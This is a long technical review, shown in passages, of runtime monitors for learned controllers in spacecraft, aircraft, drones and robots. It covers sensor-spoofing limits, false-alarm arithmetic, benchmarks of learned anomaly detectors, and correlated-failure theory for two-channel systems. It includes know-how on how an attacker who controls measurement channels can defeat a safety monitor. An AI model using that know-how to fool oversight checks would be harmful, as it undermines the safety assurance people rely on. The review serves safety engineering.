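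Rules may be worth having even if they cover only some dangers. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that a runtime assurance system doesn't get harder to verify as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again each time they change that controller. This would have helped InnoCube's team, who retrained their network after launch. But they also say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and cannot replace that confidence.

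### How many sensors can be wrong?

When two rangefinders disagree, a spacecraft needs a third to tell which is wrong, and this works only if at most one of the three is faulty.

Al-Eryani proves a general version of this for a learned controller in a mobile phone network. Some of the network's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker may control. Suppose up to *q* measurement channels can report any value. A monitor that interrupts the controller only with good reason can guarantee safety only if removing any 2*q* channels still leaves enough to determine the safety-relevant state. If each sensor measures distance directly, the monitor needs at least 2*q* + 1 sensors.

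The number doubles because a safe state and a dangerous one may differ in only 2*q* channels. When the state is dangerous, an attacker who controls half of these channels can make them match the safe state. The other half still match the dangerous state, and the monitor cannot determine which half is false. Enough channels guarantee safety if the measurements are noise-free, but with realistic noise they only make a mistake unlikely.

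Al-Eryani simulated such an attack on a network with too few reliable channels. One monitor acted on whichever explanation of the readings the attacker preferred. It never switched to the backup, and the overload grew to about 53 times the safe limit. A more cautious monitor switched if any state that fitted the readings was dangerous, and it kept the load at 58 percent of the limit. But an attacker can make this monitor switch to the backup at will, causing a loss of service instead of a loss of safety.

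Engineers can make the requirement easier to meet in two ways. First, they can design the monitor to determine only as much of the system's state as it needs to tell whether the system is in danger. In Al-Eryani's test network, the monitor could tolerate three false channels when it only had to check the total load against a limit, compared with one when it had to know the load in every cell. Second, engineers can add channels that an attacker cannot influence. If these channels are enough to tell whether the system is in danger, the monitor can work even when every other channel is false. On a spacecraft, a separate Sun sensor or rangefinder could be such a channel.

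A spacecraft can often manage with fewer sensors than the theorem requires, because a broken sensor, unlike an attacker, will seldom report exactly the value that makes a dangerous state look safe. But designers must still limit how many sensors can be wrong at once, and one calibration mistake can affect all of them.

The aviation standard *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM, 2021) requires an "input manager" between the sensors and the monitor, which rejects impossible values and compares independent measurements with known models of how the vehicle behaves. Such comparisons catch many faults, but they can also fail. The filter on the Hakuto-R lander, a check of this kind, rejected readings from a working radar.

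### Somewhere safe to go

After an intervention, InnoCube can tumble safely while its operators decide what to do. Solar Orbiter can also wait for its operators, but only while a working backup keeps its heat shield pointed at the Sun.

A car on a motorway has a harder problem, because stopping in a fast lane may cause a collision. To reach the hard shoulder, the backup has to steer through traffic, so it needs to detect other vehicles. It may have to do this with the same cameras, and perhaps the same neural networks, that caused the original fault.

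An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Auto GCAS pulls it away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot. If the pilot were still unconscious, or if the controller were a network that had failed permanently, the aircraft would soon need another rescue, and eventually a backup that could fly it to a runway. Hobbs and colleagues call a backup that only gets the vehicle out of danger a recovery guardrail, and one that can also complete the mission a reversionary guardrail. Spacecraft safe mode is a recovery guardrail, and it works so well partly because most spacecraft don't need to land.

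Proponents can fairly answer that a backup does not have to perform well. A slow, cautious autopilot that flies to the nearest airport is much easier to verify than a learned controller that does everything. But a backup still has to work when it is needed, and Hitomi's safe mode failed when the spacecraft needed it.

### What the aviation standard requires

ASTM first published its standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard mainly covers uncrewed aircraft, although its examples include Auto GCAS, where the pilot counts as the "unassured function". Other examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight control.

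The standard divides a runtime assurance system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers must develop all of these to the level of rigour set by a safety assessment, but the complex controller does not have to meet that level. They must also add up every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, much as NASA asks for spacecraft. They should set an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching back and forth.

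ASTM uses the idea of coverage to deal with missing rules and missing backups. Designers work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour, and those in which a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only where the two overlap. For example, if no backup can land the aircraft in thick fog, it may not fly in thick fog, even if the monitor detects fog perfectly. The principle is sound, but the designers' estimate of the overlap is only as accurate as the models and sensors behind it. ASTM also tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for a well-designed controller.

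The standard is less strict about physical separation. It lets designers distribute the functions across hardware and software as they wish, and it does not cover hardware and software integration. A developer could therefore put the controller, the monitor and the backup on one processor, unless the safety assessment rules it out.

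## How do small learned monitors work, and how well have they been tested?

Engineers use learned monitors for dangers they cannot define as a limit on a measurement. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone whose landing zone is covered in burning debris. The drone may have an exact position estimate and be able to land there. An engineer could add a rule about fire, but the next obstruction might be another drone or a flock of birds.

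Satellite telemetry poses a similar problem. Simple alarms catch a reading outside its limits, but a fault may appear only as an unusual combination of readings that are each normal. Operators usually find such faults by hand, which *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) describes as expensive and error-prone.

### Three designs

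The simplest design measures how much an input differs from the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. For every training image, they computed four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are. They set limits for each number that exclude its most extreme values, for instance the outermost 1 percent. The monitor computes the same numbers for each new picture and rejects it if any of them falls outside its limits. This takes very little computing power, but it can only detect that a picture is unusually bright or blurred, and would miss a truck parked on the runway.

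Another design predicts whether the controller will meet its requirements. Engineers run the neural network many times in a simulator, recording its activations (the numbers its layers compute) and whether it met the requirements. They then fit a statistical model to these records, and in flight the model estimates the probability of success from the current activations. Dario and colleagues tried a cruder version on their runway network. They recorded the values in its last layer whenever it correctly detected a runway, sorted them into groups and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects any detection whose values fall outside every box.

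Sinha and colleagues use embeddings to compare new observations with stored experience. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or picture, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists.

1. Before deployment, engineers record observations from normal, safe operation and store an embedding of each.
2. They compare each stored embedding with the others and choose a cutoff that 95 percent of them pass.
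3. In operation, the monitor embeds each new observation and finds the most similar one in the store.
4. If the similarity is below the cutoff, the monitor flags the observation.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the store contains (3, 4), a new observation at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (4, −3) has a similarity of zero. With a cutoff of 0.9, the monitor would flag only (4, −3).

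### BetterNet and the Sun

BetterNet, from the Aerospace Corporation, predicts a learned controller's performance from its activations and has been tested in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues fitted it to medium-fidelity simulations of their satellite, a CubeSat about the size of a large shoebox. BetterNet estimates the probability that the controller will keep the satellite's sensor pointed both within 30 degrees of the target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It also computes an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from those simulations, to warn that the prediction may be unreliable.

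Hobbs and colleagues then applied the fitted model to data from one test in orbit. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the sensor went outside its 30-degree limit at about 1,250 seconds. The outlier score stayed low, which indicates that the flight resembled the simulations.

A model fitted only on simulations made a sensible prediction in orbit, which is encouraging because this does not always happen. Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) used simulated images to develop a detector of unusual objects at sea for a European satellite (*Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*). The first real images differed significantly from the simulated ones, and the team concluded that reliable validation needs representative data from orbit.

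The 350-second gap is the most warning BetterNet could have given. Hobbs and colleagues do not state how far the prediction must fall to trigger an alarm, and a lower threshold would mean a later alarm.

The event was also an unusual failure, because the controller turned away from its target to avoid the Sun. No controller can both hold the target and keep the sensor far enough from the Sun when the two are less than 15 degrees apart. A backup controller that held the target would have made things worse by pointing the sensor too close to the Sun. The directions of the Sun and the target are known in advance, so a simple geometric calculation might have predicted the conflict at least as early as BetterNet did. Without a comparison against that calculation, it is hard to tell how much the activations helped.

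The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a false-alarm rate, which engineers cannot establish from one run. To show with 95 percent confidence that BetterNet raises a false alarm in fewer than one normal run in 100, they would need about 300 normal runs with no false alarms. They could get a first estimate from new simulations, but its accuracy would depend on how realistic the simulator is.

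The flight also did not include a case outside the simulated range, such as a wheel with far more friction than the model assumed, where the outlier score should rise. The score correctly stayed low in a familiar situation, but a broken score that never rose would also have stayed low.

### A fast detector with a slow language model

Large language models can judge whether a strange scene is dangerous, but often too slowly for a moving robot. Sinha and colleagues measured an average of 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 to reason through a scene and return an answer over the internet. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second, the average speed in their simulation, covers 47 metres in that time. On the drone's computer, a small model could list the objects in view and another could embed the list 18.8 times a second.

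The two models therefore have different jobs. The embedding detector checks only whether a scene is unusual. If it is, the drone moves onto a path that keeps its fallback landing sites within reach, which usually means slowing down. Meanwhile, the language model chooses between continuing the flight and landing at one of those sites.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 percent of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15 percent. These results show that the path planning works, but not that the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of anomalies, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous cases and would have let the aircraft continue in the rest. It also called for a fallback in 10 percent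 of the harmless cases.

The simulation also allowed the model only 1.5 seconds to answer, but on the real drone GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average. A longer delay forces the drone to fly more cautiously, because it must keep alternative flight paths available for longer.

Sinha and colleagues also tested detectors on simulated driving scenes based on real failures of self-driving cars, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. The table shows some of the results.

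| Detector | Dangerous scenes flagged | Normal scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, a small text model | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral, a text model about 64 times larger | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP, an image model | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, with no normal pictures from the test routes | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

The 5 percent in the first three rows is largely a result of the cutoff, which passes 95 percent of normal observations. The text models also had an advantage because they received a correct list of the objects in each scene. The drone used MPNet, which missed nearly a third of the dangerous driving scenes. Mistral took about a third of a second per embedding, so it could run only about three checks a second on the same computer.

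CLIP's false alarms rose to 57 percent when its store contained no pictures from the test routes. Its embeddings mix a scene's meaning with its appearance, so the monitor flagged an ordinary street as an anomaly if the car had not driven there before. A learned monitor that performs well on familiar routes may therefore become unreliable in new places, where operators need it.

Sinha and colleagues had specified the drone's fallback sites by hand. The same group later automated this step in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025). During normal operation, a model identifies fallback goals and anticipates possible failures. When a monitor triggers, the system quickly plans a path to one of these goals, avoiding areas it has inferred to be unsafe.

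### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny can be unworkable for a monitor that runs continuously. A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent gives 36 false alarms an hour, or 864 a day. The 5 percent rate that Sinha and colleagues used would give 1,800 an hour. If the errors were independent, there would be a false alarm every two seconds of normal flight on average. Each would start a cautious phase of about three seconds while the language model answered, so the drone would spend more than half its time in that phase.

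The usual remedy is again a persistence count. If false readings are independent and each check has a probability *p* of one, requiring *n* in a row cuts the number of false alarms to roughly

36,000 × *p*ⁿ per hour

With *p* at 0.1 percent and *n* at three, this is one false alarm in about three years.

But errors in a learned monitor are seldom independent. At ten checks a second, a drone moves only 25 centimetres between pictures, so a shadow that causes a false reading in one picture will probably cause another in the next. Suppose the monitor still gives 36 false readings an hour, but each has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The false readings then come in 3.6 runs an hour, each lasting one second on average. A run reaches three readings with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, so the persistence count removes only about a fifth of the runs.

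| Readings in a row required | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if errors come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 3.6 an hour |
| 2 | One in 28 hours | 3.2 an hour |
| 3 | One in about 3 years | 2.9 an hour |
| 10 | Practically none | 1.4 an hour |
| 44 | Practically none | About one a day |

A count of 44 readings also delays every genuine alarm by more than four seconds.

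In hospitals, too, delaying alarms prevents far fewer false alarms than the formula for independent errors predicts. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second delay removed half of the false alarms and a 19-second delay removed two thirds. If the errors had been independent from one second to the next, a delay of a few seconds would have removed nearly all the false alarms.

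One advantage of runs is that the same number of false readings produces fewer separate alarms. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) shows this for satellite navigation in aircraft. When noise stayed correlated for about 100 seconds, the chance of a new false alert after a long quiet period was less than a sixth of the chance with independent noise.

Operators can use this by treating alarms that come close together as one. In *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026), a phone that listened for sounds of distress raised 304 false alarms in 57 hours for one volunteer. Ignoring repeats for 30 minutes after each alarm cut the number to 20. This saves people's time, but a real emergency that begins within those 30 minutes may go unreported. Grouping alarms also does little for a monitor that takes control automatically, because the first alarm in each run has already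 triggered the response.

### Real faults in satellite telemetry

The best public test of learned monitors on real spacecraft data is the benchmark that Kotowski and colleagues published with the European Space Agency. It contains 14 years of telemetry from one mission and 3.5 years from another, with more than 700 million readings from each. Operations engineers and machine-learning specialists marked the anomalies by hand, along with rare but normal events such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. The first mission has 118 anomalies and 78 rare normal events, and the second has 31 and 613.

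The benchmark scores a detector mainly by its precision *P*, the share of its alarms that match a marked event, and its recall *R*, the share of events that it finds. A combined score, F0.5, gives more weight to precision because false alarms waste engineers' time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*)

On six channels of Mission 1, several standard methods at first had a precision below 0.001, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 was correct. The best method forecasts each reading and raises an alarm when the forecast errors are unusually large. After a step that prunes weak detections, its precision was 0.999, but it found only 42 percent of events.

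Two studies from 2026 report much better results on the full set of Mission 1 channels, as the table shows.

| Detector | Data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, forecasting with pruning | Mission 1, six channels | 0.999 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | Mission 1, all channels | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Alcarria and colleagues, no labels | Mission 1, all channels | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
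| Alcarria and colleagues, no labels | Mission 2, all channels | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, trained a network that learns which channels affect one another. It needs years of telemetry with labelled anomalies, which a new satellite does not have. The better of their two methods that don't use labels had a precision of just 0.08 on the same channels.

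They also report an accuracy of 0.98 and a recall of 0.63 for the graph network, but under their formula for accuracy on events, accuracy can never exceed recall. They may have scored this network by time step instead of by event, in which case the table's second row is not comparable with the others.

Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, detect anomalies without labels. For Mission 1, they train a network each month to compress stretches of 64 readings per channel into 16 numbers and then reconstruct the originals. The network reconstructs unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an anomaly. For Mission 2, they group normal readings into clusters and measure how far new readings lie from those clusters. The software resets its alarm threshold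 each month based on the most extreme recent scores, and it merges alarms less than six hours apart.

This is closer to real operations, because the detector can start running in the satellite's second month. But it missed 59 percent of events on Mission 1, and on Mission 2 it flagged about a fifth of all normal readings. Alcarria and colleagues also chose the type of detector for each mission after analysing its complete record, which no operator could do at launch. They suggest that operators could begin with a generic detector and choose a type once they have enough data, but they found that generic detectors performed poorly in early trials.

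These detectors can be small enough to run on a spacecraft. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) reports that a baseline model scored an F0.5 of 0.927 on the ESA data, and that optimized models need 0.36 to 6.25 percent of a CubeSat's memory. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (2026) proposes building a neural detector into a satellite's FDIR system. It requires an explanation for each alarm, since operators have little reason to trust an alarm whose cause they cannot check.

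The benchmark measures how well monitors detect unusual behaviour in a satellite's equipment. It does not test whether they would also detect bad decisions by a neural network controlling a healthy satellite. Most of the relevant tests used ground robots.

### A robot monitor against a clock

Many recent robots run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements. Researchers have built several monitors to predict when such a policy is about to fail. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel, which detects erratic behaviour by checking whether the policy's actions are consistent over time. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm when the robot's observations remain unusual and the policy's choice of action remains uncertain. Engineers calibrate FIPER only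 on successful runs, because making a robot fail on purpose can be dangerous.

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared FIPER with a clock that has no sensors and raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than successful runs usually do. It scored both by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Guessing gives 0.5. On the PushT task, FIPER scored 0.71 and the clock 0.97. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks.

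The clock does well because researchers often end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failed run continue to the time limit, and they count an alarm at any point in a failed run as correct. A monitor can therefore score well by raising an alarm only after most successful runs would have ended. Li and colleagues confirmed this with 816 new simulated runs, in which changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.50 to 0.97.

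FIPER does better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. On that measure, the clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER, and FIPER scored clearly higher on two tasks. FIPER also did better than chance a quarter of the way through the time limit on two tasks, although it scored only 0.60 on one of them. On PushT, it did no better than chance at any of the three points Li and colleagues checked.

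They also asked how much cameras add to what a monitor can learn from the robot's own position and movements. In 1,248 further runs, cameras raised the probability that the monitor ranked a failing run above a successful one by about 0.35 percentage points, short of the two-point target they had set in advance. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that such monitors give useful warning as a failure begins, or that acting on the warnings helps.

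This result covers particular tasks and monitors, but the comparison with a clock takes so little work that every test of a learned monitor should include it. *RoboMonitor* (2026), one of the newer designs that would benefit from the comparison, uses only camera images and the task instruction, so it can monitor a robot whose controller can't be inspected.

### When unusual inputs are harmless

Many learned monitors detect unusual events, but operators want to know which events are unsafe. In ESA's Mission 2 data, 95 percent of the marked events were unusual but harmless, so a detector can score well on the full set by finding planned manoeuvres. No method that Kotowski and colleagues tried could accurately identify nine of the real anomalies among the marked events.

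The opposite error, raising no alarm when the network is wrong, is more dangerous. A monitor that looks for novelty will make this error when the network misjudges an input that looks ordinary. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which always correctly identifies whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. The tests covered image classifiers in 54 combinations of data and network. Even when the unusual images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were blurred or brightened, or when an attacker had altered them. The share depends on the mix of images, because a test with more ordinary images contains more errors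 on them.

The perfect detector also rejected many images that the network classified correctly. In one example, the network still classified about 80 percent of the images correctly after the researchers visibly brightened them.

In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues combined the brightness monitor and the box monitor with a fixed rule that rejects images taken from outside the planned approach path. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 test images, and the three checks together cut the share with an undetected error to 10.5 percent. But they also rejected 31 percent of the test images even though the network was right on them. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left 12 percent with an undetected error, so the checks did only slightly better than chance.

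The brightness monitor was especially weak on this test. Only 21 percent of the images it rejected contained an error, barely above the rate for all images. The figure for the box monitor was 38 percent.

On badly corrupted images, however, measuring novelty was much more useful. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of images. The brightness monitor rejected all of them, while the box monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors. In the thickest fog, the brightness monitor rejected 95 percent of images, although the network was right on 71 percent. Dario and colleagues consider rejecting so many images acceptable because these conditions are rare, but they still judge that their monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

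Researchers have proposed several ways to make monitors flag unsafe inputs rather than merely unusual ones. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the network errors they catch instead of the novel inputs they detect. They also remove images that the network gets wrong from the monitor's training data, so that the monitor does not learn to treat them as normal. In their tests, removing these images raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in precision.

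Another answer is to assess each anomaly before acting on it, as Sinha and colleagues do. In one of their flights, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. A false alarm then causes a delay of a few seconds instead of ending the mission, but the language model can also dismiss a real danger.

Engineers can also define in advance how much error the controller can tolerate. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller designed to tolerate errors in the robot's perception up to a fixed bound, and a monitor that predicts when an error will exceed that bound. If the controller can tolerate an error of half a metre, an unusual image that shifts the position estimate by a few centimetres would not trigger an alarm.

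The monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts what a proposed action would lead to. It estimates the risk of failure in both the current scene and the predicted one, so it can warn before the robot acts. Liu, Qing and colleagues report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. But ReAP learns from failed runs as well as successful ones, while FIPER avoids using failed runs because they are often too dangerous to collect. For a satellite, nearly all failed runs would have to come from a simulator.

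## How much protection is left when two channels tend to fail together?

A monitor that misses 1 percent of failures will catch 99 of every 100 mistakes a controller makes only if those mistakes happen in situations that are no harder for the monitor than any others. In the 1980s, reliability engineers studying pairs of computer programs worked out how much this assumption matters. Their mathematics applies equally to a neural network and its monitor. They call each component of such a pair a channel.

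### The average of a product

Let *x* be a situation, including everything both channels depend on, such as the vehicle's motion and the state of any sensor they share. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the controller fails in that situation, and *b*(*x*) the chance that the monitor misses the failure. Because *x* already includes whatever the channels share, the chance of an uncaught failure in that situation is *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*). Averaged over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs, this gives

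chance of an uncaught failure = average of *a*(*x*)*b*(*x*) = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*

The average of *a* is the controller's overall failure rate. The average of *b* is the monitor's overall miss rate, which engineers can measure by injecting failures into a representative sample of situations. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which both channels fail together only if they fail independently. The covariance, which corrects for the link between them, is positive if the monitor tends to be weak where the controller is weak, and negative if the monitor tends to be strong there.

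Suppose both averages are 1 percent. If the covariance is zero, a failure goes uncaught in 1 situation in 10,000. Suppose instead that 1 percent of situations are hard, and that each channel fails in 90 percent of these and in about 0.1 percent of the rest. Both averages are still 1 percent, but uncaught failures in the hard situations alone now make up 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 percent, of all situations. That is 81 times the rate with zero covariance. The table shows this case and some milder ones.

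| Each channel's failure rate in the hard 1% of situations | Uncaught failures | Compared with independence | Controller failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no harder than the rest) | 0.010% | The same | 99% |
| 10% | 0.018% | 1.8 times | 98% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 25 times | 75% |
| 90% | 0.81% | 81 times | 19% |

If engineers injected failures into randomly chosen situations, they would measure the same 1 percent miss rate for the monitor in every row. To tell the rows apart, they have to test the monitor in situations where the controller fails on its own, and these are rare when the controller is good.

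The rate of uncaught failures cannot exceed the lower of the two channels' average failure rates. Two units that run the same program on the same data, as on Ariane 5, reach that limit, so the second unit adds no protection against a mistake in the program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped that channels written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the outputs decides the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

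Students in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

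Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight programs failed. One California program failed on all 323 cases where one Virginia program failed. If those two programs had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 0.3 cases on average.

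Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer with limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

A second program would still have helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 cases in a million, while an average single program failed on about 700. If one correct answer is enough, the second program would have covered about 98 percent of the first one's failures, compared with 99.95 percent if failures were independent. These figures are averages, though. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some sets of three programs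 with a majority vote were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project, that the specification was only six pages long, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that nobody had imposed a rigorous development method. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare.

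In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and so left less room for diversity. Their most important point was that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs in which one of the critics had taken part. That study also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

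The reply convincingly defends Knight and Leveson's narrow claim that the programs did not fail independently on this problem. The critics have a better case about the size of the effect, because a figure from 27 student programs may not apply to flight software. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, still considered the matter debatable in 2005, when he and two colleagues published *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Interest has revived now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

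### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how teams that never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Imagine all the programs that a large population of programmers might write for one specification. The difficulty of an input, θ(*x*), is the share of these programs that would fail on it. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

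chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

This is the earlier formula with *a* and *b* both equal to θ, because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So on average, two programs from the same population almost always fail together more often than independence predicts. A particular pair may do better, but an engineer cannot count on that just because the teams worked separately.

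Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one condition, each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, instead of the 0.25 expected if they were independent. When one coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely to hold, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. Similarly, when one program fails, the input is probably a hard one.

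The effect can be large even if hard inputs are rare. In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assume that 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail and that the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs then fails about 100 times less often than a single program, while independence predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to choose the difficulty values themselves because nobody had measured any.

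### Channels with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* that engineers can make simultaneous failure less likely by building the two channels with deliberately different methods. They gave each method its own difficulty function, so the extra term becomes a covariance between two different functions. This covariance can be negative, in which case the two channels would in theory fail together less often than independent channels.

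Suppose the controller and monitor each still fail in 90 percent of their hard situations, but those situations now differ. A camera-based controller might struggle in glare, and a radar-based monitor near large metal structures. Each still has an average failure rate of 1 percent, but uncaught failures drop to about 1 in 52,000, a fifth of the rate under independence. This pair would get the same individual test scores as the pair with shared weaknesses, but have about 420 times fewer uncaught failures.

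It is hard to predict whether two methods will have this effect. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Using different languages made the programs more diverse, partly because some mistakes were more common in one language than another. But extra versions helped less as the individual programs became more reliable. Ashmore and colleagues note that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, treats diversity as additional protection because engineers usually cannot measure it.

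According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse flight-control software on the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers. That communication helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Rasmussen argues for designing spacecraft fault protection together with the control system for a similar reason.

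### A monitor that may be perfect

Estimating the covariance for a new system is rarely practical. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how engineers can avoid estimating it if one channel is simple enough.

Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it has no faults. Its designers therefore had to show only that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all.

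Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, so they use the probability that the channel is imperfect, which means that it would fail in at least one situation. Both channels can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Even then,

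chance that both fail ≤ (chance that the complex channel fails) × (chance that the simple channel is imperfect)

Multiplying is valid here because perfection is a property of the whole channel, so it does not vary from one situation to the next. A hard situation that makes the complex channel more likely to fail does not make the simple channel more likely to contain a flaw. In the first formula, *b*(*x*) can never exceed a fixed number, which has no covariance with anything.

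A monitor that misses 1 percent of failures can leave 0.81 percent of situations with an uncaught failure, as in the worked example. If the monitor instead has a 1 percent chance of containing any flaw, that share is at most 0.01 percent on average, however hard the situations are. The average combines a 99 percent chance that the monitor never misses a failure with a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw, which at worst makes it useless.

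### What engineers must show first

The bound requires engineers to know both probabilities, but in practice they have to estimate them. A failure of the complex channel in testing might make them suspect that they misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on the simple channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for whatever could defeat both channels. For a monitor that watches a continuously running controller, the result is

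rate of uncaught failures ≤ rate of shared failures + (controller's failure rate) × (chance that the monitor is imperfect)

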